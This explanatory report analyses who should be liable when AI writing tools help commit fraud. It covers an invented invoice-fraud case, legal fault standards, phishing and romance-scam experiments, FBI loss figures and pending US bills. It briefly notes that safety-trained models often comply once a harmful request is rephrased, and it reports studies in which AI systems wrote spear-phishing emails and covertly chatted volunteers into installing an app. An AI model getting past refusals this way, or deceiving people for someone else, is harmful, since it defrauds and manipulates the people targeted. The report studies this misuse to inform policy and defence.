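# Who Should Be Liable When General-Purpose AI Writing Tools Are Used for Fraud

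## Who takes part in an AI-assisted fraud, and what liability means

Fraud means getting money or property by deceit. An AI writing tool produces text on request using a language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of existing text. Most such tools are general-purpose, meaning that they have many lawful uses and nobody built or advertised them for fraud. People use them to write letters, advertisements and reminders, and some use them to write the messages that a fraud depends on.

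Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, by paying for it or by being punished. The fraudster is liable, but fraudsters are often anonymous, abroad or broke. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay, or whom no court can reach, judgment-proof. So attention turns to everyone else involved: the company that trained the model, the company that sold the tool, the email service, the banks, and the victim, who bears the loss if nobody else pays.

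Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses by email as someone the recipient already deals with, relies more on ordinary business prose than any other kind of fraud. The FBI's page *Business Email Compromise* gives the example of a regular vendor whose invoice arrives with an updated mailing address. Nordea's *Beware of manipulated invoices*, a Nordic bank's warning to its customers, describes an invoice that is correct except for a small note about a new account number. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only 135 of those complaints mentioned AI, but that count is a poor measure of how often criminals use it, because the recipient of a well-written email can seldom tell whether AI wrote it.

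### An invented case

The following case is invented but follows the pattern Nordea describes. A company sells the public a marketing-writing app that runs on a language model another company trained. One customer has the app write 3,000 polite payment reminders in the names of real vendors, each with new bank details. Six firms pay $20,000 each, $120,000 in all.

The company that trained the model is the *developer*. The company that offers the app is the *deployer* (one company can be both), and the customer is the *user*. The developer and deployer together are the *suppliers* of the tool. This report calls the businesses that the user impersonates *vendors*, to distinguish them from the suppliers.

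The case has four variants:

- Variant A: the requests look ordinary and nobody complains.
- Variant B: the app's logs show one account using 300 vendor names, two written complaints arrive, and service continues.
- Variant C: the user runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it, and the developer neither sees nor controls the use. There is no deployer.
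- Variant D: the seller advertises the tool for fake invoices.

Variant D resembles real products. *ScamGPT*, a 2025 primer on generative AI and scams by Swartz, Marwick and Larson, contrasts commercial chatbots, which generally have some safeguards against fraud, though imperfect ones, with grey-market products such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which have none.

### What a plaintiff or prosecutor must prove

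Legal systems define fraud in slightly different ways, but the core elements are much the same. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation* (2024), a standard instruction for civil juries, gives one version. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact to them, knew it was false or made it recklessly, without caring whether it was true, and intended them to rely on it. The plaintiff must also prove that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

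A text generator can supply the wording of the statement, but not necessarily what makes it false. The sentence "please note that our bank details have changed" is true when the real vendor sends it and false when the fraudster does. The falsehood comes from the borrowed name and the substituted account number, and in the invented case the user supplies both. The knowledge and intent are also the user's, at least in variant A.

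The tool plausibly matters to the victim's reliance on the message. Swartz and colleagues point out that these systems write grammatical text in the right tone, personalized to the recipient, and that they can work in details of a company or imitate an executive's style. A reminder that reads like the vendor's last ten is easier to believe than one full of mistakes, though how much easier is an empirical question. The loss itself then happens at a bank.

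The California instruction also requires the defendant to have made the representation to the plaintiff, which is an obstacle to suing a supplier directly for fraud. The deployer never wrote to the six firms, and the developer had even less to do with them. A claim against either would normally have to be based on something else, such as *secondary liability* (liability for helping or inducing someone else to commit a wrong) or negligence.

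Criminal fraud has somewhat different elements. Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly took part in a scheme to get money by false pretences, acted with intent to "deceive and cheat", and used an electronic communication to carry out the scheme. The false statement must have been capable of influencing someone to part with money, but prosecutors need not prove that anyone relied on it or suffered harm. So while only the six firms that paid have a civil claim for deceit, a prosecutor could charge the whole scheme, including the reminders that recipients threw away. The victim's carelessness also matters less. A civil defendant can argue that a firm was unreasonable to pay a new account without checking,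 but according to the commentary to the criminal instruction, a victim's negligence is no defence in investor and mortgage cases.

### What each party can see and stop

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) points out that harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. This draft guide for developers came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the federal standards agency NIST. It is mainly about weapons, cyber-attacks and abusive imagery, but the point also applies to fraud. The user in the invented case also needed a list of vendors and their customers, an account to receive the money, a way of sending 3,000 emails, and six people willing to pay.

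The developer knows the model best. It chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and decides who gets access and on what terms. How it releases the model determines what it can see afterwards. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability, distinguishes a company that only creates a model from one that also hosts it for users, because hosting gives the company more control and lets it see the conversations. With an open-weight release, as in variant C, the developer can't see them. Refusals are a weak barrier. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that models trained to decline harmful requests would often comply once someone rephrased them, and a fraudster who wants a polite payment reminder can ask for it directly.

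The deployer knows who signed up for an account (or what name they gave), and it can keep the sequence of requests and close the account. No single reminder in variant B would look odd to a person reading it, but three hundred vendor names on one account would. A bookkeeping agency might have an innocent explanation for that many names. The deployer can't see whether a given bank account belongs to the vendor.

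Statutes may draw these lines differently. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress in 2025, defines a deployer as anyone, "including a developer", who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes or for a third party's use. Under that definition, the fraudster in variant C, who works alone on a home computer, is a deployer.

The next participant is the provider that carries the message, usually an email service but sometimes a social network or messaging platform. It can see the sending address, mail volume and recipients' complaints, and can filter messages or block the sender. But it has no record of the vendor's real account number to compare with the one in the message.

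The banks see the money. The payer's bank can see that a customer is paying an account for the first time, and the receiving bank can see large sums arriving from strangers. The FBI reported that 86 percent of payments in business email compromise went by wire or ACH, the American system for transfers between bank accounts, so the banks are nearly always in a position to notice something. They can also sometimes undo the damage. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft, and the banks froze $679 million, 58 percent of it. (Those incidents are a tiny share of the million or so complaints that the FBI received that year, so nobody should read 58 percent as the odds for an ordinary victim.)

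In one of the FBI's examples, an elderly home buyer in Missouri followed emailed instructions in March 2025 to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI got the account frozen. The next month, a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank now knew about the account, so it could identify the fraud from the account number, however convincing the email was. It contacted the sending bank, which recalled the wire.

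The last participant is the victim, who, unlike the suppliers, has the vendor's old bank details and a phone number. Nordea tells customers to call before paying a changed account, using a number they have looked up themselves rather than one from the invoice. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* gives similar advice and suggests that companies consider having two people approve each transfer. A phone call takes a few minutes and would probably have saved each of the six firms $20,000, but a busy accounts department may not call about every changed detail.

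Only the user sees the whole fraud. Everyone else sees either the words or the money, and usually just a part of that.

### Kinds of liability and the ladder of fault

A party can be liable in three ways, and more than one can apply at once. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the result may be prison or a fine. In a civil case, the victim sues, normally for compensation, and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a regulatory case, a public agency enforces rules on business conduct, and it can often order a company to change its practices or pay a penalty without waiting for a victim to sue. The six firms care most about civil liability because its main purpose is to get their money back. Their loss is a *pure economic loss*, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property, and courts are often more reluctant to award compensation for this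 kind of loss. If several parties are liable, separate rules determine how much each one pays.

Most of the disagreement about suppliers concerns fault, meaning how blameworthy a party must be before it is liable. The higher the level of fault the law requires, the fewer defendants a plaintiff or prosecutor can hold liable.

| Rung | What someone must prove about the defendant | Who might stand there in the invented case |
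|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the fraud to succeed | The user; probably the seller in variant D |
| Knowledge | It knew about the fraud, whether or not it wanted it | The deployer in variant B, if staff read the complaints and believed them |
| Recklessness | It saw a serious risk and carried on regardless | The deployer in variant B, if staff suspected fraud and let it go |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care, and the harm was foreseeable | The deployer in variant B, if nobody opened the complaints |
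| Strict liability | No fault at all, only that its product or activity caused the harm (often also that the product was defective) | Possibly a supplier in any variant, even A |

Variant B appears three times because its facts don't establish what anyone at the company thought. Lawyers handle this uncertainty with two concepts. *Willful blindness* means deliberately avoiding the facts, for example by telling staff not to look at the logs, and courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge. *Constructive knowledge* is what a party is treated as knowing because it should have known it from the facts it had. Because constructive knowledge doesn't require deliberate avoidance, it is much easier to prove and much more worrying for a company with millions of users.

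Different claims require different levels of fault. Just Security explains that to prove the crime of aiding and abetting, prosecutors generally have to show that the helper acted with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, not just that the helper knew about it. For civil deceit, recklessness is enough. Negligent misrepresentation requires even less, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation* limits it to statements that the defendant had no reason to believe. Strict liability is rare in criminal law but familiar in civil claims over defective products.

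### Three positions on who should pay

Under the developer position, the company that trained the model should be liable for the harm, because it made the product and can build in safeguards before anyone uses it. A proposed US Senate bill would adopt much of this position. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, a note from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, developers would face claims in both negligence and strict liability, including for financial harm.

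Under the deployer position, the company that offers the tool to the public is responsible because it sets the terms of use and can monitor accounts. SIIA, a software trade association, argued for sharing this responsibility when it told NIST that an earlier draft of the agency's misuse guide focused too much on developers and should also cover deployers and the companies in between.

Under the user position, the person who used the tool to deceive is liable and its suppliers are not, unless they took part in the fraud. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to this for developers. It recommends that Congress stop states from penalising them for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", while leaving states free to enforce their general fraud laws against both developers and users.

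## Measuring what the writing tool added to the fraud

A victim who sues a supplier has to show that the supplier made a difference. Lawyers check this with the *but-for test*: but for the defendant's conduct, would the victim still have lost the money? If so, then in most cases the defendant didn't cause the loss, however careless it was. (Passing the test isn't enough. Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the fraudster's own crime breaks the connection.)

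How much the writing tool added to the fraud depends on what the actual events are compared with. If there were no AI writing tools at all, the user in the invented case might have sent everybody the same template, hired a writer, or given up. If only this app were missing, the user would probably have used a rival app. The third comparison is with the same app run carefully, which in variant B means the deployer closed the account when the second complaint came in. If five of the six firms had already paid by then, care would have saved only the sixth firm's $20,000. A claim for carelessness depends on this last comparison, but nearly all the research compares AI with no AI.

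A writing tool can add to a fraud in at least five ways. It can improve the text, so that more recipients believe it, or produce text faster, so that the fraudster sends more of it. It can also translate, personalize each message with facts about the recipient, and keep up a conversation for weeks, which romance scams require. The payment reminders in the invented case need competent text, produced quickly, and a little personalization (the right vendor's name and style), but no translation or conversation.

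### Experiments with phishing emails

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give up information, and spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. Researchers can't take people's money, so they count clicks instead. This is a serious limitation here because many people who click a link would never wire $20,000.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people recruited around universities, who expected targeted marketing. An ordinary spam email got 12 percent of its recipients to click, and an email by human experts got 54 percent. The rate was also 54 percent for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent without help, and 56 percent when a person could correct the AI's work. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’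 Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same click rates.

The AI's click rate was 42 percentage points higher than that of ordinary spam and the same as a skilled human's. Each group had only about 25 people, and the AI and expert click rates each have a standard error of about 10 points, so either could in fact be more effective than the other.

The effect on labour was clearer. Looking up a target and writing to them by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes. The AI system did it for about four cents. The researchers then estimated when phishing would pay better than an ordinary job. On their middle assumptions, expert spear phishing never did, while AI phishing did once the cost of building the system was spread over about 10,000 targets. If that is right, some AI-written frauds wouldn't exist without AI, because nobody would have found them worth the effort. *Devising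 and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier paper from Heiding's group, similarly argues that cheap AI can change which kind of attack is the best choice. But the profitability estimate depends on the share of clicks that turn into money. The researchers had no credible figure for that, so they borrowed 2.35 percent from legitimate online marketing.

A much larger experiment found smaller effects. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training.

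| Email | People who got it | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a human | 99 | 24.2% |

The AI's generic email did no better than a recycled human template, so better text alone seems to have added nothing. Personalization did add something. A senior phishing researcher personalized emails far better than the AI did but needed seven minutes for each, while the AI's emails cost about three cents each.

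Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate, which is probably too high. They could personalize emails only for people with something about them online, whereas most people who got the generic emails had nothing online. Fortunately, they also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public profiles, and those people clicked more often: about 7 percent for the AI's version and 5 percent for the human's. Against that baseline, AI personalization roughly doubled the click rate of a human-written template. (With so few clicks in the comparison groups, the ratio is rough.)

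Other features of the study push the click rates down. The university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small models that they could run on their own hardware. A fraudster in late 2026 can use far better ones. Those models might exceed the human's 24 percent click rate, which Czybik and colleagues treat as an upper bound, because it reflects what one person could write in two minutes after five minutes of research.

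Some other experiments are less useful for establishing causation. In 2025 Reuters journalists, working with Heiding, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 percent clicked. This shows that some older people fall for such emails, but without human-written emails for comparison, it can't show what the AI added. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails, and the more personalized an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. This fits with personalization being what matters, although people rating emails for researchers may be more or less alert than people going through their inboxes.

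### Translation and long conversations

In a romance-baiting scam, someone builds a relationship with the victim over weeks of messages, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Organized crime groups run these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of trafficking. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text.

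From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish drafts, translate, and draft replies based on the chat so far. The tool may make the most difference in translation, because a worker who knows no Portuguese can't court someone who speaks only Portuguese without translation. But machine translation existed long before chatbots, so the chatbot's added effect is to make clumsy Portuguese natural.

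To measure the effect of the AI itself, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent (roughly ten people) did so for the AI, and 18 percent (roughly four) did so for the human. The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70 percent of their messages.

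That is a big difference, but the comparison is imperfect. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so people may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. Installing a free app is also very different from investing one's savings.

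The interviews suggest that AI's role was more modest at the time, mostly making existing workers faster and more fluent. Insiders said that senior staff still handled the stage when the victim pays, and that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an AI system to run the conversations. Gressel and colleagues had no reports of a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

### Complaint figures and developers' reports

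The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, the type of fraud in the invented case, accounted for only $30 million, about 1 percent of all losses from that type of fraud.

These figures mix written text with cloned voices and fake videos. Like the count of business email complaints, they also leave out victims who didn't notice the AI. The FBI takes the gap between the $632 million and total investment-scam losses of more than $8 billion as evidence that many victims don't notice, but the gap could also exist because most investment scams used no AI. Even a perfect count of frauds committed with AI would include some that would have happened without it.

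beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have adjusted for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without realizing that AI was involved.

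Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried to test causation more directly. They looked for a break in the trend in two public databases of abuse reports when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and found one in both. Weekly reports of malicious internet addresses jumped by 1.12 million, roughly a quarter above the earlier trend, and weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams by 722, roughly three-quarters above it.

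It's hard to put much weight on this. The address database covers many attacks that involve no writing, such as flooding a website with traffic. The cryptocurrency database is closer to fraud, but FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, had collapsed earlier the same month, which could easily have affected both scams and the reporting of them. The jump remained after Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin, but they didn't compare it with trends in crimes that ChatGPT couldn't have helped with. The jump is also oddly sudden, since one would expect criminals to take time to learn a new tool. The data end in October 2023, and Luu and Samuel themselves urge caution about inferring causation.

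Only developers can see what fraudsters typed. OpenAI publishes accounts of users it has banned, including one in August 2026 about scam operations in Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. These accounts can show that scammers use a tool and what they use it for, but they are much weaker evidence of what the tool added. A developer can see someone asking for a love letter in Spanish, but usually not whether the recipient paid or what the scammer would have sent without the tool. It also knows only about the users it caught, and it chooses which cases to publish.

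AI writing tools also prevent some fraud. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Losses avoided this way don't appear in complaint statistics.

### Would the fraud have happened anyway?

Sceptics can point to the FBI's totals. Reported losses rose by about half in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT was released, and by between a fifth and a third in each year since. Something other than language models was therefore already driving online fraud upward. The increases in dollars are less favourable to the sceptics, at $3.4 billion in 2022 and more than $4 billion in both 2024 and 2025.

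One reason may be that fraud was never limited by a shortage of text. A fraudster also needs a bank account to receive the money, and each extra payment into it makes the bank more likely to notice. If the user in the invented case could safely receive only six payments, a tool that persuaded 20 firms instead of six would add little to the loss. This argument is weaker for romance scams. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze than a bank transfer, and when 87 percent of an operation's staff work on finding and courting victims, conversation is clearly a large part of the cost.

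Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that scammers want replies only from the most gullible people. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes time, and most people who reply eventually become suspicious and drop out. A ridiculous email full of mistakes helps the scammer because less gullible people delete it. If Herley is right, a tool that fixes the spelling might make some scams less profitable.

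But Herley's argument depends on replies taking a lot of work to handle, and a tool that drafts the replies reduces that work. The scammer can then talk to more people who have doubts, and may prefer a more believable email. The argument also hardly applies to false invoices. The recipient either pays or doesn't, with little conversation, so the fraudster has no reason to put anyone off.

Substitution is the objection that matters most to an individual supplier. If the deployer had closed the account, the user could have opened one with a competitor or downloaded a model. In the university experiment, Czybik and colleagues generated all the personalized AI emails with models they ran themselves, so no commercial provider could refuse or ban them. On a strict but-for test, a supplier can argue that its tool made no difference because another would have done the same job.

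Switching models takes effort, and scammers seem to care which one they use. Thirty of the 34 insiders described using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT, and managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Scammers wouldn't go to that trouble if every model suited them equally well. In a small trial, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles of targets than their local models did. So a ban might leave the fraudster with a somewhat worse tool, in which case the supplier of the better one would have caused the difference.

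The other reply is about fairness. If every supplier can point to its competitors, none is treated as having caused a loss that they jointly made possible. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, faces a similar problem in the textbook case of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either would have been enough. Neither fire passes the but-for test, yet courts don't usually excuse both of the people who lit them. The analogy is imperfect because both fires burned, while the user never opened the competitor's app. A supplier would say that the two-fires exception therefore shouldn't apply. A victim would say that a supplier whose tool helped with the fraud shouldn't escape liability just because a competitor's tool might have helped too.

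### Separating the added loss from the total

In the invented case, six of 3,000 recipients paid $20,000 each, a response rate of 0.2 percent. Suppose that without the app the user would have sent 3,000 copies of a human-written template, and that half as many firms would have paid. This is roughly the ratio from the university experiment, if one assumes that payments rise and fall with clicks, which nobody has tested. The response rate without the app is then 0.1 percent:

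- Total loss with the app: 3,000 × 0.2% × $20,000 = $120,000
- Loss without the app: 3,000 × 0.1% × $20,000 = $60,000
- Loss the app added: $120,000 − $60,000 = $60,000

The last figure changes a lot with what the user would have done instead.

| Without the app, the user would have ... | Firms that pay | Loss without the app | Loss the app added |
|---|---|---|---|
| given up | 0 | $0 | $120,000 |
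| sent a human-written template | 3 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| spent 100 hours writing personal emails | 4 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| used an equally good AI tool | 6 | $120,000 | $0 |

The row for personal emails is based on seven minutes per email, as in the university experiment, which gives about 860 emails in 100 hours. Each email is assumed to be a little over twice as effective as one from the app, again judging by clicks.

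Even if everyone agreed on $60,000, the victims would have trouble collecting it. Each firm has to show that it would more likely than not have kept its money without the app. If the app doubled the response rate, the chance of that is exactly 50 percent for each firm, which isn't enough. All six would lose their cases, and the supplier would pay nothing for an added loss of $60,000. If the app instead tripled the response rate, only two firms would have paid anyway, and the chance for each of the six rises to 67 percent. All six could then win, and the supplier would owe $120,000 for an added loss of $80,000. Some American courts use similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals, and look for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of disease.

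A real case would have evidence about particular people as well as averages. A clerk might testify that she paid because the reminder matched the vendor's usual wording, or that she never read past the amount due. The fraudster's own records would be the best evidence. If the fraudster had sent a few thousand reminders before signing up for the app, a court could compare how many firms paid then and afterwards, instead of relying on a ratio based on university staff clicking on links.

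## Holding only the fraudster liable

A supplier that loses the argument about causation can still argue that only the user should be liable, because the user committed the fraud even if the tool made it easier.

Under existing fraud law, a false invoice is the same crime whether the fraudster types it, hires a writer or asks a chatbot. A 2024 Utah law makes this explicit for consumer protection, where a business can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the misleading statement. The user is also the only one who intended to defraud anyone. In variant A, the deployer received the same request that honest bookkeepers make every day, so making it pay would be liability without fault.

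The other argument is that making suppliers liable could lead them to block honest users. Suppose a writing app has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to fraudsters. A filter that catches 90 percent of the fraudsters and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everyone else would stop 90 fraudsters and about 10,000 honest users. A supplier that has to pay for every fraud it misses, but not for the honest users it turns away, has good reason to use that filter anyway. The Federal Trade Commission had a similar worry when it withdrew its order against the writing tool Rytr in 2025.

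This argument weakens as the evidence against an account gets more specific. Few honest customers write in the names of 300 vendors. If a check for that pattern wrongly flagged one honest account in 100,000, it would block about ten out of a million honest customers. Such a check would be worth having even if it caught only half the fraudsters.

### The White House framework

In its framework for artificial intelligence of 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that states not "penalize" developers for other people's unlawful conduct. This is the most prominent backing for holding only the user liable. The framework also asked Congress for more law enforcement against AI impersonation scams that target vulnerable people such as the elderly. These recommendations have no legal force, and *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues,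 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the framework a "legislative wish list".

The proposal's effect would depend on how Congress turned that one sentence into a statute. The sentence restrains only states, so federal prosecutors and agencies could still act against a developer. It protects "AI developers", a term the framework doesn't define, so it may or may not cover the deployer in the invented case. "Penalize" covers fines, but it's unclear whether it also covers compensation. This is the main question for the six firms, which would be suing for compensation under state law. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, another law firm's note, describes the proposal as a limit on state-law penalties, while others read it as ruling out liability in general.

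This recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the other one, that states keep enforcing their general fraud and consumer protection laws. Suppose a state attorney general fines the deployer in variant B under an ordinary consumer protection statute for serving the account after two complaints. The state can enforce the statute because it is a general law. But the fine is also a penalty connected with a customer's fraud, so if the deployer counts as a developer, the state can't impose it. Perhaps the White House meant that states may punish a developer for its own wrongdoing but not for its customers'. Even then, the framework doesn't specify when ignoring a customer's fraud becomes the developer's own wrongdoing.

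Cooper and colleagues compare the proposal with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, the 2005 federal law that blocks most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it should have known was likely to misuse it, or a company that caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. If Congress copied those exceptions, the proposal might well not protect the deployer in variant B.

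Guns are also an imperfect comparison for hosted tools. A gun shop loses control of the gun when the customer leaves with it, whereas the deployer of a hosted tool serves each request itself and can stop at any time. The open-weight model in variant C is much more like a gun.

*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, separates a duty to design a product safely from liability for what users do with it. California's SB 243, for instance, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users in crisis. An operator without one breaks the law whatever its users do. A state could similarly require writing apps to verify business customers before they send invoices in a company's name.

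But Tran doubts the distinction would hold for broader duties. If a state required companies to keep monitoring users, or to update safeguards as users' behaviour changed, a developer could argue that the state was really penalising it for its users' conduct. Tran expects legislatures would respond with narrower rules. Narrower rules would be a particular problem for fraud, because the only warning signs in variant B, the 300 names and the two complaints, appear after the user has signed up and started work.

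The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* calls the White House framework as a whole a sensible basis for policy. MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called it "Mad Max for the AI industry". Just Security criticises a neighbouring recommendation, that states shouldn't unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, because AI can make a lawful activity risky in new ways. That recommendation wouldn't help the fraudster, since fraud is unlawful either way, but it could obstruct a state that wanted to restrict automated payment reminders, which are lawful when a person writes them.

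### Progress in Congress and the states

Congress had not enacted the White House's proposal by early December 2026, and the main drafts since March have taken different approaches. Senator Marsha Blackburn released her own draft two days before the framework, and the law firm Alston & Bird lists developer liability among the differences between the two. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's summary of the draft, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), mentions no protection for developers whose models other people misuse. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft would preserve general state laws, rules on how companies deploy AI, and common-law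 remedies, which are based on judge-made law and include negligence claims, so the six firms could still bring a negligence claim under state law.

The same two members later introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill would override only new state requirements for transparency about catastrophic risks.

The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, comes closest in Congress to protecting developers from liability. It would give them immunity from civil suits if they met certain conditions. The bill was written for professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI to serve clients, so it wouldn't clearly cover an anonymous fraudster's use of AI. The AI LEAD Act would instead create a federal right to sue developers and deployers. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe listed both bills as having gone no further than introduction.

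In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for developers, aimed at catastrophic risks, in a bill that would also override state AI laws. They had not published any text, so outsiders could not tell whether the override would affect fraud claims. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has since proposed a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers. In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the Congress that convenes in January to want heavier regulation, but notes that their bills would have to survive a presidential veto. Broad federal protection for developers and broad new federal liability both look unlikely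 for now.

Texas already has a limited form of the protection. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, a company isn't liable because another person used its AI system in a way that the act prohibits. But this defence applies only when the state attorney general sues under the act, which deals with matters such as discrimination and encouraging self-harm, so it doesn't block an ordinary claim for fraud or negligence. The act also prohibits developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging crime, a description that fits the seller in variant D fairly well.

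### Prosecuting and suing users

Prosecutors can charge fraud involving AI without a special AI offence. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with wire fraud, alleging that he had used bots to stream AI-generated songs billions of times and collect the royalties. The alleged deceit was passing off bots as listeners, so the same charge would have applied if people had written the songs. The indictment also describes the chief executive of an AI music company as a co-conspirator, but doesn't charge that person. A rule that held only fraudsters liable would still cover a supplier who knowingly joined a fraud.

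Several bills would increase the punishment. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise maximum fines for mail, wire and bank fraud to between $1 million and $2 million, and set maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years for fraud committed with AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025). Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a bank, so the main change for the user in the invented case would be the fine, which is currently capped at about $250,000.

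Two other bills would ban AI impersonation with intent to defraud. The AI Scam Prevention Act would cover impersonating "any person", which in law usually includes a company. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would cover impersonating an "individual", real or imaginary, so it might not cover a reminder sent in a company's name. In August, Steptoe's tracker listed all three bills at the introduction stage, although the June House draft incorporates the first. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026) reports that a House committee approved several fraud bills in May, but the bill it describes in most detail would only have federal agencies write a strategy.

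Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complained that the June draft doesn't address consumer fraud. That is a little overstated, since the draft includes heavier penalties, but these would do very little for victims because fines go to the government. It's also doubtful that they would deter fraud, since criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught matters more to offenders than the length of the sentence.

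Technology companies also sue people who abuse their services, partly for breaking the terms of service. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service and generate harmful images. Microsoft didn't know who the defendants were when it sued, but later named people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In November 2025 Google sued the unidentified operators of Lighthouse, a kit for sending phishing texts. Such suits can help because a court can order the seizure of websites and servers even if no defendant turns up. But they protect the company's service and don't normally get victims' money back.

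### How much money victims get back

If only the fraudster is liable, a victim can recover money only if someone identifies the fraudster, brings them within a court's reach and finds money they haven't spent. Each step often fails. Third Way, a think tank, estimated in 2018 that fewer than 1 percent of malicious cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. The estimate is old and rough, but arrest would be unlikely even if the true rate were many times higher.

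Fraudsters are harder to hold liable when they operate from another country. In October 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running scam compounds that used forced labour. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 but sent him to China, not to the United States. The American government had already taken control of about $15 billion of bitcoin that it linked to the scheme. It is therefore sometimes possible to seize the money without having the defendant in custody, though few fraudsters leave that much in one place.

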